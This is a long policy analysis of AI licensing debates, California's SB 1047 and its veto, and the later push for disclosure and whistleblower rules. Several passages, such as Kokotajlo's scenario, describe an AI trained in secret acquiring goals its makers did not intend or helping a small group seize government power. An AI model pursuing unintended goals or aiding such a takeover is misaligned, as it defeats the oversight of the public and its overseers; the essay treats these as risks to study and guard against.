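Howard limits this argument to the case where AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary, with perhaps some regulatory capture, and "we can live with it". Critics who think the danger is science fiction can't use the argument, but it is hard for safety advocates to dismiss because it starts from their own assumption about how powerful AI could become.

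The first step is sound. The second exaggerates what licensing would involve. Anderljung and colleagues would have put no extra restrictions on models that pose no severe risk, and would have kept only the dangerous ones from the public. The third step is true, but licensing has little to do with it, since OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 as a service and keeping the weights to itself. A license adds to the gap only if somebody would otherwise have released a comparable model. By Howard's own estimate, the best open models in July 2023 were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones but worse than GPT-4.

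The fourth step fits badly with his other claims. Howard says that hundreds of companies could afford a training run even if it cost more than a billion dollars. In that case, a small elite would form only if officials refused most applicants, or if the first developers used their models to pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. He expects both. Licensing would give a board the final say over who may build the technology, and he thinks that board could become the most powerful group in the world. But companies can pull ahead by using AI to improve AI with or without licensing, and a licensing authority might be the only body able to slow them down. The fifth step is a guess about history, and Howard offers little evidence for it.

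Howard also claims that the white paper fails to address the power of those who hold the full model. That is not quite fair to the published version, in which Anderljung and colleagues admit that licensing could centralize power. They proposed giving the authorities power to act against abuses of market dominance, and supporting wide access to useful, low-risk AI systems. These measures treat concentration as a problem of market share, but Howard is worried about what the owner of a model can do with it. A company with few customers could still own the most capable model in the world, and competition law doesn't help much with that. Anderljung and colleagues also asked which checks and balances would be needed to prevent abuse by governments, but left the answer to others.

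The claim that nobody could check the license holders is only partly right. Howard says they would know far more than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. But licensing would narrow the knowledge gap between company and government, because the company would have to show officials its test results. It would not narrow the gap for the public unless the authority published those results.

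Howard opposes restricting access to models. He argues that open models would let many more people find and counter threats, as open-source software has done in computer security, and that "most people are not Bad Guys". His argument depends on whether defense can keep up with attack. A published software flaw can be repaired within days, but a new pathogen, which one person can release, may spread for months before anyone has a vaccine. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between attack and defense among the questions they could not settle. Howard proposes protecting the places where harm could happen. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a pathogen, he says, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

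He also thinks there is no hurry, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below one percent. This is the weakest part of the essay, because his case against licensing matters only if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, while his case for waiting rests on a forecast that this almost certainly won't happen soon. People who expect powerful AI within a few years may accept his warning about power and still think there is no time to wait.

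Howard proposes regulating uses of AI instead of licensing, with liability for people who misuse it and special rules for high-risk applications. This isn't obviously lighter than licensing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that use-based rules can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. Howard praises the EU AI Act for regulating high-risk uses, but the 2023 draft, as BigDATAwire described it, would have required companies to get approval before using AI in some cases, such as employment or education. Like licensing, this would have required prior permission, and it would have applied to many more companies.

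Howard also supports disclosure rules. He wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he suggests that developers publish how they built and trained a model, as food companies print nutrition labels. Narayanan and Kapoor called for mandatory transparency reports from AI companies on 26 June 2023, sixteen days after their attack on licensing. So leading critics of licensing were asking for transparency two years before safety advocates settled on it. They mostly wanted to inform users and supply facts for a debate about present harms, while the safety plans that California's 2025 law requires are about catastrophic risk.

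### How safety advocates came to accept it

The critique did not persuade most safety advocates at first. Participants in the workshops of August 2023 had already judged licensing unworkable, but when Toner and Fist reported in October on that summer's discussions, the reasons they gave were practical: good safety practices for frontier models did not yet exist, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules might push developers to find ways around them. They mentioned capture by powerful companies as a risk but did not argue that licensing would leave a few people with power that nobody could check.

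According to Toner, many safety advocates had also long assumed that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. A few projects could agree to slow down if they came close to AGI without knowing how to control it, and a government could watch them more easily. A 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, had concluded that reducing the number of competing teams helps.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, attacked this assumption in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. Toner says he had been sharing a draft among safety advocates since mid-2024. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide what their systems can do, for fear of public anger, competitors and a shutdown. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months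 to announce a new capability. While the project was secret, only a few dozen people would work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI system with goals its makers did not intend, which the people in charge wrongly believe is safe. If the system happened to have the intended goals, the same small group could tell it to help them take over the government. He says he used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up a race, and that he hadn't taken concentration of power seriously enough. He had thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now believes the race is happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse such power.

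Kokotajlo's remedy differs from Howard's. He wants companies to report their internal capabilities, publish the argument that their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists. He also recommends the transparency proposals he wrote with the policy analyst Dean Ball.

The essay doesn't discuss licensing, and its argument could support either side of the licensing debate. A licensing authority that required regular reports would make secrecy harder. But Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the president, who would then see any employee who spoke out as a traitor, so a license from the president's appointees would not protect anyone.

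His version was probably easier for safety advocates to accept than Howard's, because they did not have to choose between safety and liberty. He argued that concentration makes losing control of AI more likely, since so few people would be looking for the mistake. Safety advocates also didn't have to support publishing the weights of dangerous models.

A month later, Toner gave the criticism a name that caught on, borrowed from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. The book contrasts dynamism, a world of constant invention and competition, with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Postrel's stasists ask people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions, much as a license application does. Toner doesn't think AI safety is stasist by nature, but she counts the 2023 push for licensing among its stasist policies, along with the preference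 for fewer projects and the attempt to limit access to dangerous technology.

She thinks transparency, which she calls "everyone's favorite consensus recommendation", fits well with dynamism because it gives people information to act on and makes criticism easier. She says much the same of whistleblower protection, and she likes third-party audits because they help make commitments credible. A license could do that too, since an authority can withdraw it from a company that breaks its promises. She objects to making companies ask permission, but she does not reject state power altogether. She would still want some friction before a company openly releases a frontier model.

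Toner also gives the best evidence of when safety advocates accepted the argument. In a footnote, she says they had long discussed permanent dictatorship with the help of AI as an existential risk, but in her experience it became a reason to doubt centralized control only "fairly recently". If she is right, most advocates accepted the concentration critique well after the workshops had turned against licensing. The critique may explain why they did not return to licensing, but it does not explain well why they first gave it up. Toner is only one observer, however, and she may have noticed the change late or unusually early.

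Other evidence suggests that the argument had spread by 2025. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) profiled the problem for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address the world's most pressing problems. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded Toner's essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, for its course readings.

But accepting the argument hasn't led to much work on the problem. 80,000 Hours calls it so neglected that nobody can yet tell how hard it is to solve. In a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration*, the writer says far too few people work on it and can name only three groups that do, including their own.

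### Does decentralization help if people are dead?

Toner imagines safety advocates responding to the critique by saying that "dynamism doesn't help you if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and she agrees. On this view, advocates should accept some risk of tyranny to avoid a greater risk of catastrophe, because a company or state with too much power might eventually lose it, whereas extinction is permanent.

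Toner answers that preventing the worst outcomes is only the first step. A world that survives by handing all power to a few people has not succeeded either, and a dictatorship with advanced AI might also be permanent. She disagrees with the strictest advocates about how often survival requires central control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined inventions as balls drawn from an urn, with a black ball standing for a technology that would destroy civilization. He argued that surviving one would take constant worldwide surveillance. Toner says that if such technologies exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She suspects many inventions are gray, meaning their danger depends on how society handles them, and she thinks safety advocates ignore how much harm surveillance would do if there were no black balls.

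This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which kind of technology AI is. If the danger comes mainly from misuse that society can prepare for, openness and outside criticism look better than licensing, but if one mistake by any developer could be fatal, the number of developers matters a great deal. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single AGI project, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

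One published reply to Toner raises the problem of speed. The kind of order Postrel describes takes time to grow from the bottom up, as people make lasting commitments and learn which rules work. If AI changes the situation every few months, those rules may never form. This weakens the hope that decentralized experiments will produce good rules before they are needed, but it isn't an argument for licensing, because a licensing agency would also struggle to keep up.

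A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that transparency would spread power. The commenter argued that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI, whether the developers or the president, holds the power, and that telling the public about it changes little. Kokotajlo had already conceded part of this, writing that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from more people first.

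The trade-off was still unresolved in July 2026. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the ways AI could go badly partly by whether they call for more control or wider distribution, and warns that a measure that helps with one danger may worsen another. Kokotajlo has tried to combine the two. On a Lawfare podcast he discussed "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with several co-authors, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by making their AI research highly transparent.

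## What did California's SB 1047 require, and why was it vetoed?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five months after Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a federal licensing regime and two months before the Center for AI Policy published its permit bill. Even the strictest version of SB 1047 required no license and left the developer to decide whether a model was safe enough to train or release. The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom required considerably less.

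### The bill as introduced

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, however little compute its developer had used.

Its central device was the "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and possible later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, mainly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting by itself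 in ways that would be criminal for a person.

A developer that could make the determination had to send its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. Most of the other duties then no longer applied. The determination would have been easy to make for a model expected to score lower than one already known to be harmless, but a company trying to build the most capable model in the world could rarely have ruled out the danger in advance. That company could still train its model, but first it had to guard the weights against skilled and well-funded thieves, build a way to shut the model down, write a safety protocol and follow the division's guidance. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained after these steps, it could not start training.

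That last rule was the hardest to apply, because the company had to judge a model that did not exist yet.

### What changed by August

The best record of who wanted which changes is Anthropic's letter of 23 July (2024) to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic opposed the bill as it stood but said it would support it if legislators made a long list of amendments. The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Some changes were made earlier, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes an intermediate version.

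| Provision | February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute; a fine-tuned model counts as new above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | The $100 million test was there by June; Anthropic asked for a $10 million floor on fine-tuning |
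| Safety protocol | Had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe; copy to the state | Had to reflect "reasonable care"; redacted copy published | Anthropic criticized the old standard and asked for publication |
| Ban on training | Applied while an unreasonable risk remained | None; the ban covers use and release | Absent from the committee's June summary |
| Shutdown ability | Every copy in "a person's" control | Only copies the developer controls | Open-model developers feared a kill switch in models they downloaded |
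| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 | The Assembly privacy committee added compulsory audits in June |
| Incident reports | To the division within 72 hours | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Anthropic asked for 15 days and did not get it |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations | Covers contractors and advisers too, and dangers that break no law | Anthropic asked for narrower protection and did not get it |
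| State body | Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board approves rules written by an existing agency | Anthropic asked for the division's removal |
| Attorney general | Had to sue over suspected violations; could seek fines without any harm | Could sue; fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic asked for this, and for tighter limits on other lawsuits |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" did the most to lower the standard. Reasonable assurance requires a company to have grounds for confidence that the disaster will not happen, while reasonable care requires it to do what a careful developer would do, even if its judgment turns out to be wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analyzing an early version, noted that existing state law already made people responsible for injuries resulting from a lack of ordinary care. The final standard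 was therefore closer to what a court might have applied anyway, though it went further by applying before anyone was hurt.

The final bill changed which remedies the attorney general could seek before any harm occurred. Under the February text, a court could fine a company for any violation, but could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That text put no such condition on an order to shut down a model. The final text instead required harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for injunctions. Critics who said that Wiener had given up enforcement before harm were therefore only partly right. In August, Anthropic complained that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill through injunctions.

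An earlier version of the bill let courts order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model, according to a summary published that summer by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Anthropic called deletion an extreme remedy, since it could destroy an asset that had taken years and huge sums to create, and suggested letting companies keep a few heavily guarded copies. The final text drops the list of specific orders and allows injunctions and any other relief a court thinks appropriate.

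Some amendments strengthened the bill. Audits, which had been close to optional, became annual and compulsory. Employees could report a dangerous model even if the company was breaking no law, and companies had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates on their response. Under the February version, only the state would have received the protocol, but the final version required companies to publish redacted copies of it and of each audit. By August, SB 1047 therefore contained most of a disclosure law as well as a duty of care. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, kept many of the disclosure requirements but dropped the duty of care.

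In its July letter, Anthropic proposed that developers should have to publish a safety protocol but should choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly check that companies published their protocols, followed them and told the truth about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, it wrote, and applying that policy to a single product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. It warned that a regulator with no experience of building such models might order the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them.

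Anthropic had an obvious interest in writing its own rules, but its evidence is specific and somewhat embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable. It also shows why a company's own plan is a weak safeguard. If the people who wrote the policy couldn't tell what it required, an attorney general would struggle to prove that the company had broken it.

### Was it a permission regime?

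Critics called SB 1047 a licensing scheme so often that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded in its June analysis. In a passage meant to correct misconceptions, the committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

That was true of every version in the strict sense, because none required an official's approval. But the earlier versions had several features of a license. Under the February version, a developer that couldn't rule out danger would have had to follow all of the division's guidance, and its protocol would have had to meet any further criteria the division set. The division could also have charged a fee for filing certificates. A company that ignored the guidance had no permit to lose, but the attorney general would have been required to sue it. The company's lawyers may have seen little difference between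 guidance enforced this way and conditions on a license.

The June version of the bill came closest to licensing. From January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using a covered model or offering it to the public. A private firm, not the state, would have signed the certificate, but it would have worked much like a license because a developer could not have released a model without it. The committee denied creating a licensing regime in the same document that proposed this rule.

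By the final text, an annual audit that produced a report with recommendations had replaced the certificate. Anthropic's July letter goes through the bill section by section and does not mention audits, so the certificate was probably removed because of some other objection. Under the final bill, a company could release its model without waiting for the auditor's opinion or anyone else's approval. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers, which is a better label than licensing.

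A more careful version of the complaint holds up. A vague duty backed by heavy penalties can make a cautious company act as though it needs permission, and SB 1047 provided no one to grant it. A license holder knows it has approval, while a company under a duty of care finds out in court, perhaps years later, whether its judgment was reasonable. Liability works this way for most dangerous products, but those come with decades of cases and industry standards, and frontier AI had neither.

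The complaint about open models also has some merit. The duty to shut models down covered only those the developer controlled, so Wiener's supporters had a good answer to the fear of a kill switch. But the duty to prevent catastrophe also covered copies that other people had modified, and in June the committee's staff doubted that a developer could meet it. Anyone could fine-tune a model with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that went into it, before responsibility passed to them. Yet OpenAI had said that its models changed their behavior after 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). If leaked figures are right, GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

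The California Legislature left the final bill unclear about modified copies of a model. Read literally, its definition of a model derivative excludes copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the ones that worried open-model developers. This looks like a drafting error. A company's tests would still have had to account for later modifications, including ones that remove safeguards. A company that published the weights of a covered model would have taken the risk that someone could turn them into a weapon.

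Only a company that had spent over $100 million on compute for one model would have faced that risk, and in 2024 that mostly meant Meta. The bill placed no duties on the start-ups and universities that built on Meta's models, but it gave them the same reason to worry as licensing had.

### Who supported it, and who fought it

Three non-profits sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is linked to the group behind the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice organizes young people, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy. The sponsors assembled a coalition that included more than 70 academic researchers, several unions, over 180 artists, and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the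 bill, as did Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company.

Most of the companies the bill would have covered opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI, which worried that it would hamper innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken the United States' technology lead and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry.

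OpenAI's opposition is the most striking because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and SB 1047 required far less. The bill also would not have covered the products OpenAI was selling. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. One explanation is that regulation is easier to support when it is years away. Another is that Altman had asked for a national agency and the company did not want to answer to one state. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the company's case in an August letter to Wiener, but opposing a state bill does not show whether a company prefers federal rules or no rules.

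Anthropic ended up slightly closer to the sponsors than to the other companies. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The sponsors later summarized this as a belief that the bill was "good on balance", which is slightly more favorable than the letter. Anthropic still disliked the injunctions, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the rule that cloud providers must identify customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model. It also thought the bill's supporters had made enemies needlessly by leaving in burdensome and unrelated provisions until very late.

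Anthropic, which had done the most to soften SB 1047, argued in its August 2024 letter that any law should require companies to disclose their safety practices. But it warned that disclosure alone would let a company declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so it also wanted "harder incentives" such as stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators. It thought that in two or three years good practice might be settled enough for the state to prescribe it.

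Members of Congress from Wiener's own party were a bigger obstacle to the bill than the trade groups. On 15 August, the day the committee amended the bill, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. They included Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, whose districts cover parts of Silicon Valley. They said the bill would create risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", according to Pluribus News. Four days later they wrote to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledging that the amendments had improved the bill but saying that substantial problems remained with its "underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). This suggests that a list of amendments like Anthropic's would not have satisfied them.

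Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. He called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford HAI, thought the August amendments were more about appearances than substance, and that they appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers.

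The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. It approved the softened version 29 to 9 on 29 August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The amendments more or less won over Anthropic, but the bill lost votes in the Senate.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, though in his message to the Senate he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe (Newsom, 2024). He said that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He rejected the claim that states have no role in national security risks, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

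His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size. He made it in two ways:

- Smaller, specialized models might turn out as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security.
- The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

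Governor Gavin Newsom thought the bill covered both too little and too much. He added that any such law should be based on evidence about where AI was heading and keep pace with the technology.

The bill's omission of small models was a strange reason for a veto, because leaving them out does not make a rule for large models worse. The objection has merit, and even defenders of compute thresholds call them a crude first filter, but it supports a broader bill. The February version was broader, since it covered any model that performed about as well as the biggest ones. By August, legislators had dropped that test and added a $100 million floor, which reassured smaller firms but exposed the bill to Newsom's objection. Keeping the test would have met more resistance from start-ups.

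From 2027, a state agency would have revised the bill's compute threshold every year in light of new evidence, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor. Newsom was right on this point, because if developers had learned to make dangerous models for $20 million, the bill would not have covered them until legislators acted.

His second point, about settings, fits SB 1047 badly. The setting matters a great deal when a system decides who gets a loan or reads a patient's scans, but much less for the disasters SB 1047 covered. Rules for hospitals and banks may never reach someone planning a biological attack, which was one of Anderljung and colleagues' reasons for not regulating uses alone. The bill also had developers assess each model as a whole, not function by function, and its ban applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The cost of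 an audit is real, but it is unlikely to keep anyone from offering a simple feature on a model that cost more than $100 million to train.

Newsom also said the bill would set up a board "to oversee the development of these models". The final text gives the board a narrower role. The board approves the agency's rules on thresholds and audits and its guidance to developers, but has no power over any particular model.

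### Does his objection count against disclosure laws?

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would also miss a small but dangerous model. The worry about false security may apply more strongly to SB 53, because the public would see a company's safety plan without any legal standard for how good the plan must be. Newsom still signed it in 2025.

The two decisions can be partly reconciled, because a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law. If the threshold takes in a harmless model, a disclosure law requires only some paperwork from its developer, while a duty of care might lead the developer to hold the model back. Disclosure would also help produce the evidence about AI's direction that Newsom said he lacked. But this defense answers only half of his objection, that the threshold covered too much. If regulators are watching the wrong models, publishing documents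 about those models doesn't help.

The following year, Newsom signed a law that set its threshold in the same way but left companies freer. His stated reason for the veto therefore can't fully explain why he rejected SB 1047's duty of care but accepted a disclosure law.

In his veto message, Newsom does not argue that the bill would entrench large companies or give the state too much control, and he doesn't mention open models. His nearest points are a general concern for innovation and the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. So, at least on the record, Howard's 2023 argument about concentration of power did not decide the fate of SB 1047. Anthropic had come closer to that argument in July, when it warned that the Frontier Model Division would have very wide latitude and that the division's "political agenda" might harm start-ups and independent developers.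 Legislators then removed the division.

Legislators removed one provision about concentrated corporate power from the bill. The February text required developers and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned anticompetitive behavior in deciding who got access. Anthropic had asked the Legislature to delete that section, arguing that it was unrelated to catastrophic risk. The final text kept a plan for a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, but the plan depended on money that legislators had not yet approved.

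### The sponsors' answer

The three sponsors replied the same day in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener said Newsom was complaining that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and wished the governor's office had offered its criticisms in time to amend the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry that wanted no rules. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety, because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

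The sponsors also claimed that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill. They did not give the wording of the question, and campaigns usually publish polls that favor their side, so the figure is weak evidence of how voters would have weighed Newsom's objections.

The sponsors promised to keep working for a "strong AI safety law", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the veto would not stop them. Nobody in the release suggested trying again with a weaker bill. Wiener objected that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable, and that the veto left developers of a very powerful technology under no binding restrictions from any American policymaker. He said he looked forward to engaging with the AI safety working group Newsom was setting up.

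## How did disclosure become the common proposal after the veto?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. By the following July, people who had been on opposite sides of the bill were asking for much the same law. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test results, and bar them from punishing employees who reported a danger. Most of these ideas were older than the veto, and some had appeared while the legislature was still considering SB 1047.

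### The employees' letter and a plan for reporting

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the secrecy they worked under. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter.

It grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company that April. The exit papers contained a secret promise not to criticize OpenAI, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said in a later episode with him, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, that this put millions of dollars at risk. TechRepublic reports that on 18 May Altman said he was "embarrassed" by the provision and would change it. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

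The letter made a broader complaint. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that companies knew a great deal about their systems' abilities and the quality of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could not fill the gap, because whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to make four commitments:

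- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to give staff an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information after other channels had failed

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a center on AI safety at Northwestern University, thought the letter focused on legal protections and missed the more important debate about AI's effects on society. He has a point, since the signatories did not say how a company should handle a dangerous model. But they had identified a problem for every later disclosure proposal, which is that employees can't easily report a company for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported dangers even when no law was broken. The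 alternative was to make companies publish their own rules, so that employees could report them for ignoring those.

Two months before the letter, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) set out a system for companies to report safety information. Four of its ten authors, including Anderljung, had also co-written the 2023 white paper that described licensing and recommended giving regulators more visibility early on. So some of the people most associated with licensing were working on reporting before SB 1047 failed.

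Under their proposal, a developer would tell the government about training runs in progress, planned uses, test results, accidents and near misses. Other developers would see only the parts about risks and safeguards, and only if they filed reports themselves. Selected outside experts would see the same parts. After an accident, for example, competitors would learn what the model had done but nothing about its design or training data.

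Kolt and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties. Officials would need enough expertise to understand the reports and enough security to protect them. Companies might report inaccurately, and a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage some from testing rigorously. They suggested protecting companies from liability arising from their reports, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Auditors approved by regulators could help catch such misreporting.

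President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, not to the public. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which made federal reporting a much less promising plan. Companies can publish documents on their websites no matter who is president, which probably helps explain why later proposals put public disclosure first.

### A critic and a supporter of SB 1047 agree

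On 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, had been one of the best-known critics of SB 1047. Kokotajlo had supported it. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill, but agreed on four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

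- **New capabilities.** A company would tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how, and the US AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Goals.** Companies would publish the documents that set out the goals and principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published some.
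- **Safety cases.** Companies would publish their reasons for thinking that a model would pursue its intended goals, or at least that it would not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive details.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees would get protections modeled on those in the final text of SB 1047.

In 2023 Marcus wanted outside scientists to check a safety case before a company could get a license. Ball and Kokotajlo kept the safety case but specified that it would not need a regulator's approval. They hoped that scientists and the public would read it and object to its mistakes.

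Kokotajlo said on The Cognitive Revolution that the safety case for a model like GPT-4 could be one paragraph explaining that the model was too limited to do the things people feared. He expected the document to grow as models improved, because the public would ask harder questions and the company's public relations staff would go to the researchers for answers. Critics had accused him of "safety washing", because other industries expect a safety case to be far more rigorous. The accusation is partly fair, because his process relies on outsiders asking the right technical questions and on a company answering them candidly when the answers might embarrass it.

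The article's main argument, however, was about power. Leading companies now published little of their research, so the public might not know what it was deciding whether to regulate. Ball and Kokotajlo thought companies could build systems of "world-changing capability" more or less entirely in secret, and that only the companies and the most senior officials might know about them. They called this a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

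This turned the fear of concentrated power from an argument against safety advocates into an argument for disclosure. In 2023 Howard and others had argued that licensing would let a few companies and officials decide who could have advanced AI. Ball and Kokotajlo pointed out that secrecy could produce the same small group without any licensing law. If that is right, people who fear concentrated power cannot simply oppose regulation. They can easily accept disclosure because it gives officials no say over who may build a model and weakens one source of the group's power, its monopoly on knowing what the models can do. Safety advocates wanted the same information to spot dangerous mistakes.

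Ball told the podcast that he began writing about AI because he feared centralized control, a world in which the CIA, a trading firm and a drug company have superintelligence "and not you". Kokotajlo feared that a company and the executive branch would jointly control an army of AI systems more tightly than any dictator has controlled human soldiers. This fear had made him more sympathetic to open models.

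Their proposal to publish a model's goals comes from the same worry. In 2024 hidden instructions led Google's Gemini to add racially diverse people to pictures, which was embarrassing but did little harm. Kokotajlo asked listeners to imagine a far more capable system that everyone consulted, with an agenda known only to the few people who had written it. This risk exists even if the model works exactly as its makers intend, so tests for accidents would not reveal it.

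Ball and Kokotajlo also had a practical reason for proposing transparency, which they described as "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other regulation. They disagreed about what should follow. Ball thought AI companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because good rules for such an uncertain period would be very hard to write. He hoped that private institutions would develop to check the companies, as insurance had developed for merchant ships, and gave METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an early example. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take more decisions away from the companies. He said transparency would prepare the way for "more competent weighty regulations or interventions later".

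Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked Kokotajlo and Ball why they did not also require an outsider to inspect the training process. Kokotajlo fully supported the idea. Ball was open to outside checks but thought the government would do them badly and produce an AI that never said anything offensive, "but it might kill us all". This disagreement is probably why the four measures include no audits.

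Without audits, enforcement depends on employees. Labenz objected that a company could push out likely whistleblowers. He also suggested that it could stop writing the documents it would have to publish, for example by training a model on users' ratings instead of written principles. Ball called the whistleblower measure a bet. He guessed that about 250 people mattered at these companies, that many of them had integrity, and that the companies could not do without them. He doubted that a publication rule would much change how companies trained their models. Kokotajlo accepted that managers might keep potential whistleblowers out of important decisions, but thought the protections were worth having.

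### What the governor's experts recommended

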